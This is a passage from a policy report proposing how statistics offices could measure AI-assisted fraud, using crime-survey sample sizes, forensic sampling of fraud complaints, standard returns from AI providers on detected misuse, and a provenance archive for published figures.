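| Aim | Simple random sample | With a design effect of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
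| Estimate a 0.5 per cent rate to within 0.1 points | 19,100 | 28,700 |
| Estimate the change between two years to within 0.1 points | 38,200 each year | 57,300 each year |
| Have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent | 85,900 each year | 129,000 each year |

The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviewed 31,350 people in the year to March 2026, according to ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026). On the same assumptions, that sample is just large enough for the first aim. But if the share of adults who were victims rose by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, the survey would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise. Small yearly changes in the survey's estimates would mostly be due to chance.

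A small country needs almost as many interviews as a large one. A country with 300,000 adults would need about 18,000 interviews, or 6 per cent of its adults, while a country with 50 million would need to interview fewer than one in 2,500. With 2,000 interviews, the small country would expect to find about ten victims, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. It could interview 6,400 people a year and combine three years of results, but this would give only a three-year average.

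Online surveys may make large samples more affordable. ONS scheduled a test of an online crime survey for October 2026 and expects the first results in spring 2027. But people may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer at home, so a switch would also require running both surveys in parallel for a time. Household surveys also leave out businesses. ONS cites a Home Office survey in which 27 per cent of businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous year, and that survey could include questions about AI.

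### Checking what victims miss

Even a very large survey would count only the cases in which victims noticed the AI. Measuring the other cases requires a mandatory question about AI on the complaint form and a forensic check of the answers.

The question would be whether the victim thinks the offender used AI, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the options. "Don't know" is necessary because a required question without it would produce guesses. A follow-up question would record the reasons for the victim's answer. A separate box would cover frauds that merely advertised an AI product.

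Britain would be a good place to try this. The City of London Police launched a national service, Report Fraud, in December 2025, and its first annual assessment already refers to reports in which victims identified AI as a factor (Sims, *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*). ONS's *Improving the quality of fraud and computer misuse statistics* (2025) describes built-in audits and a planned process for removing duplicate reports. Removing duplicates will lower the count even if fraud doesn't fall, so this change also needs an overlap between the old and new counts. The police inspectorate has no plans to inspect how the service records fraud, but a forensic sample would partly fill that gap.

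In the invented example below, the service receives 100,000 complaints and examiners investigate a random sample from each group.

| Victim's answer | Complaints | Examined | AI confirmed | Estimated AI-assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 1,600 |
| No or don't know | 98,000 | 1,500 | 60 | 3,920 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 460 | 5,520 |

The form alone would give a count of 2,000 AI-assisted frauds. The estimate from the sample is 5,520, or between about 4,500 and 6,500 after allowing for chance. Victims wrongly suspected AI in 400 cases and missed it in 3,920, so they recognised only 29 per cent of AI-assisted frauds. Most of the examinations go to cases where victims did not suspect AI, because these account for almost all the uncertainty. If each case took two working days, the 2,000 sampled cases would occupy about 18 examiners for a year.

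The proposal's main weakness is that examiners often can't prove that an offender did not use AI. An unrecorded phone call leaves nothing to test, and nobody can establish from the text alone that a person wrote an email. If the examiners couldn't decide 500 of the 1,500 cases in the second group, the share involving AI could be anywhere from 4 to 37 per cent. They should publish undecided cases as a separate category, and return to any case in which the police later seize the offender's devices. The reopened cases wouldn't be a random sample, but they could show in which kinds of fraud victims are least able to notice AI. The examiners should also receive some test cases, made with and without AI, so that the office can measure their error rate.

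If examiners can determine whether AI was used in most of the sampled cases, the forensic sample gives small countries a cheaper way to estimate how many people fall victim to AI-assisted fraud. Suppose 5 per cent of adults are victims of fraud each year, and AI plays a part in 10 per cent of cases. A survey of 5,000 people and a forensic sample of 1,000 cases would together give an estimate of 0.5 per cent for AI-assisted fraud, to within about 0.11 percentage points. That is nearly as precise as a survey of 19,100 people, and it includes cases where victims didn't notice the AI. The estimate assumes that fraudsters use AI as often in unreported cases as in reported ones.

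### What statisticians should get from AI providers

Every provider above a set number of users would file the same quarterly return, giving the number of accounts, conversations and tokens by country and product. For misuse, it would report how many conversations the provider's detector flagged, how many of those staff read, and how many they confirmed as misuse. The provider would also run the previous year's detector on a sample of current conversations, to show whether a rise in flagged conversations came from more misuse or from better detection.

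The office could learn more by matching providers' business customers to its own register of firms. The register records each firm's industry, which providers probably don't have the information to determine. Goldschlag proposes this matching for the United States, under the confidentiality rules that already bind the statistical agencies. He points out that the agencies match patent holders to business records in much the same way. He would also like the large AI companies to use one standard method for turning conversations into statistics about tasks.

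Conversations are much more sensitive than customer lists, so the text should stay on the provider's computers. Statisticians would send their queries there and receive only counts, with a little random noise added to protect individuals. If the noise typically changed a count by 20, it would hardly affect a category of 10,000 conversations but could halve one of 40. Counts of rare misuse would therefore be the least reliable. The office should publish only broad categories and let vetted researchers study the rare ones in a secure setting, even though some detail will never become public.

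The law should also forbid the office to pass individual records to the police or tax authorities. If users thought these records could lead to their arrest, those with something to hide would move to models that nobody monitors. Statisticians who came across a planned crime could not report it to the police, but providers already have staff who look for such plans.

Some people have already moved to open-weight models that they run on their own machines, and reports from providers won't count them. Researchers can survey firms and workers about whether they do this. Criminals won't answer truthfully, but devices seized from them may show which model they used. If a third of the offenders in those cases had run their own models, providers' figures would probably be missing a large share of offenders, however good the providers' detectors were.

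### An archive of where figures come from

Each figure in the archive would have a permanent page recording who counted what, the exact survey question or counting rule, the population, the dates and the number of respondents. For example, the page for the FBI's $893 million would explain that any complaint that referred to AI was included. A figure derived from another would link to the original, so readers could have traced INTERPOL's $484 million to a police operation.

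The archive would keep every version of a figure, which would ease the conflict between speed and accuracy. The office could publish a first estimate within six weeks and a revised one on a fixed date a year later. It could also publish the size of past revisions, so that if first estimates had usually risen by 8 per cent when revised, readers could allow for that.

### Who should be in charge

The organisations with the best data also have a stake in the results. AI providers would like misuse to look rare, and a police cybercrime unit may get more money if it looks common. The statistics office should therefore choose the samples, set the publication dates and release the results without showing them to the police or providers beforehand. Both would still do much of the work, because they hold the records.

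Independence from both doesn't guarantee good data. The Crime Survey for England and Wales had a target sample of 46,000 households a year in 2012, but the target is now about 31,000. In 2022 the survey temporarily lost its official accreditation because of concerns about its low response rate. A monitoring system would need funding fixed for several years, partly because a trend is of little use if the sample shrinks halfway through. Governments could fund it through a levy on large AI providers, provided that the providers had no say in how the office spent the money.

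### A version that could start within a year

A government could begin with existing surveys and a small forensic team:

- In the first three months, the statistics office publishes version one of the definitions and opens the archive with figures that are already in wide use.
- By month six, it adds two questions on intensity to an existing business survey and two to a survey of workers. The fraud reporting service adds the AI field to its form.
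- From month six, three or four examiners investigate 300 complaints: 100 in which the victim answered "yes" and 200 in which they didn't.
- By month twelve, the largest AI providers file a first return voluntarily, and the office holds a field trial of the victim survey questions.

Even the small forensic sample would be useful. If it found the same proportions as the larger example, and the examiners could decide every case, it would put the share of AI-assisted frauds that victims recognise at between about 17 and 48 per cent, whereas the estimate of American losses in AI-assisted fraud had to assume a range of 20 to 80 per cent.

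A national victimisation rate would take longer to produce. When ONS added fraud to its crime survey, it ran a field trial and then put the questions to half the sample from October 2015. It published the first estimates in July 2016, separately from the main crime total, and needed two full years of answers before it could validly compare one year with the next. If an AI module followed the same timetable after a trial in 2027, it would produce its first year-on-year comparison in about 2030.
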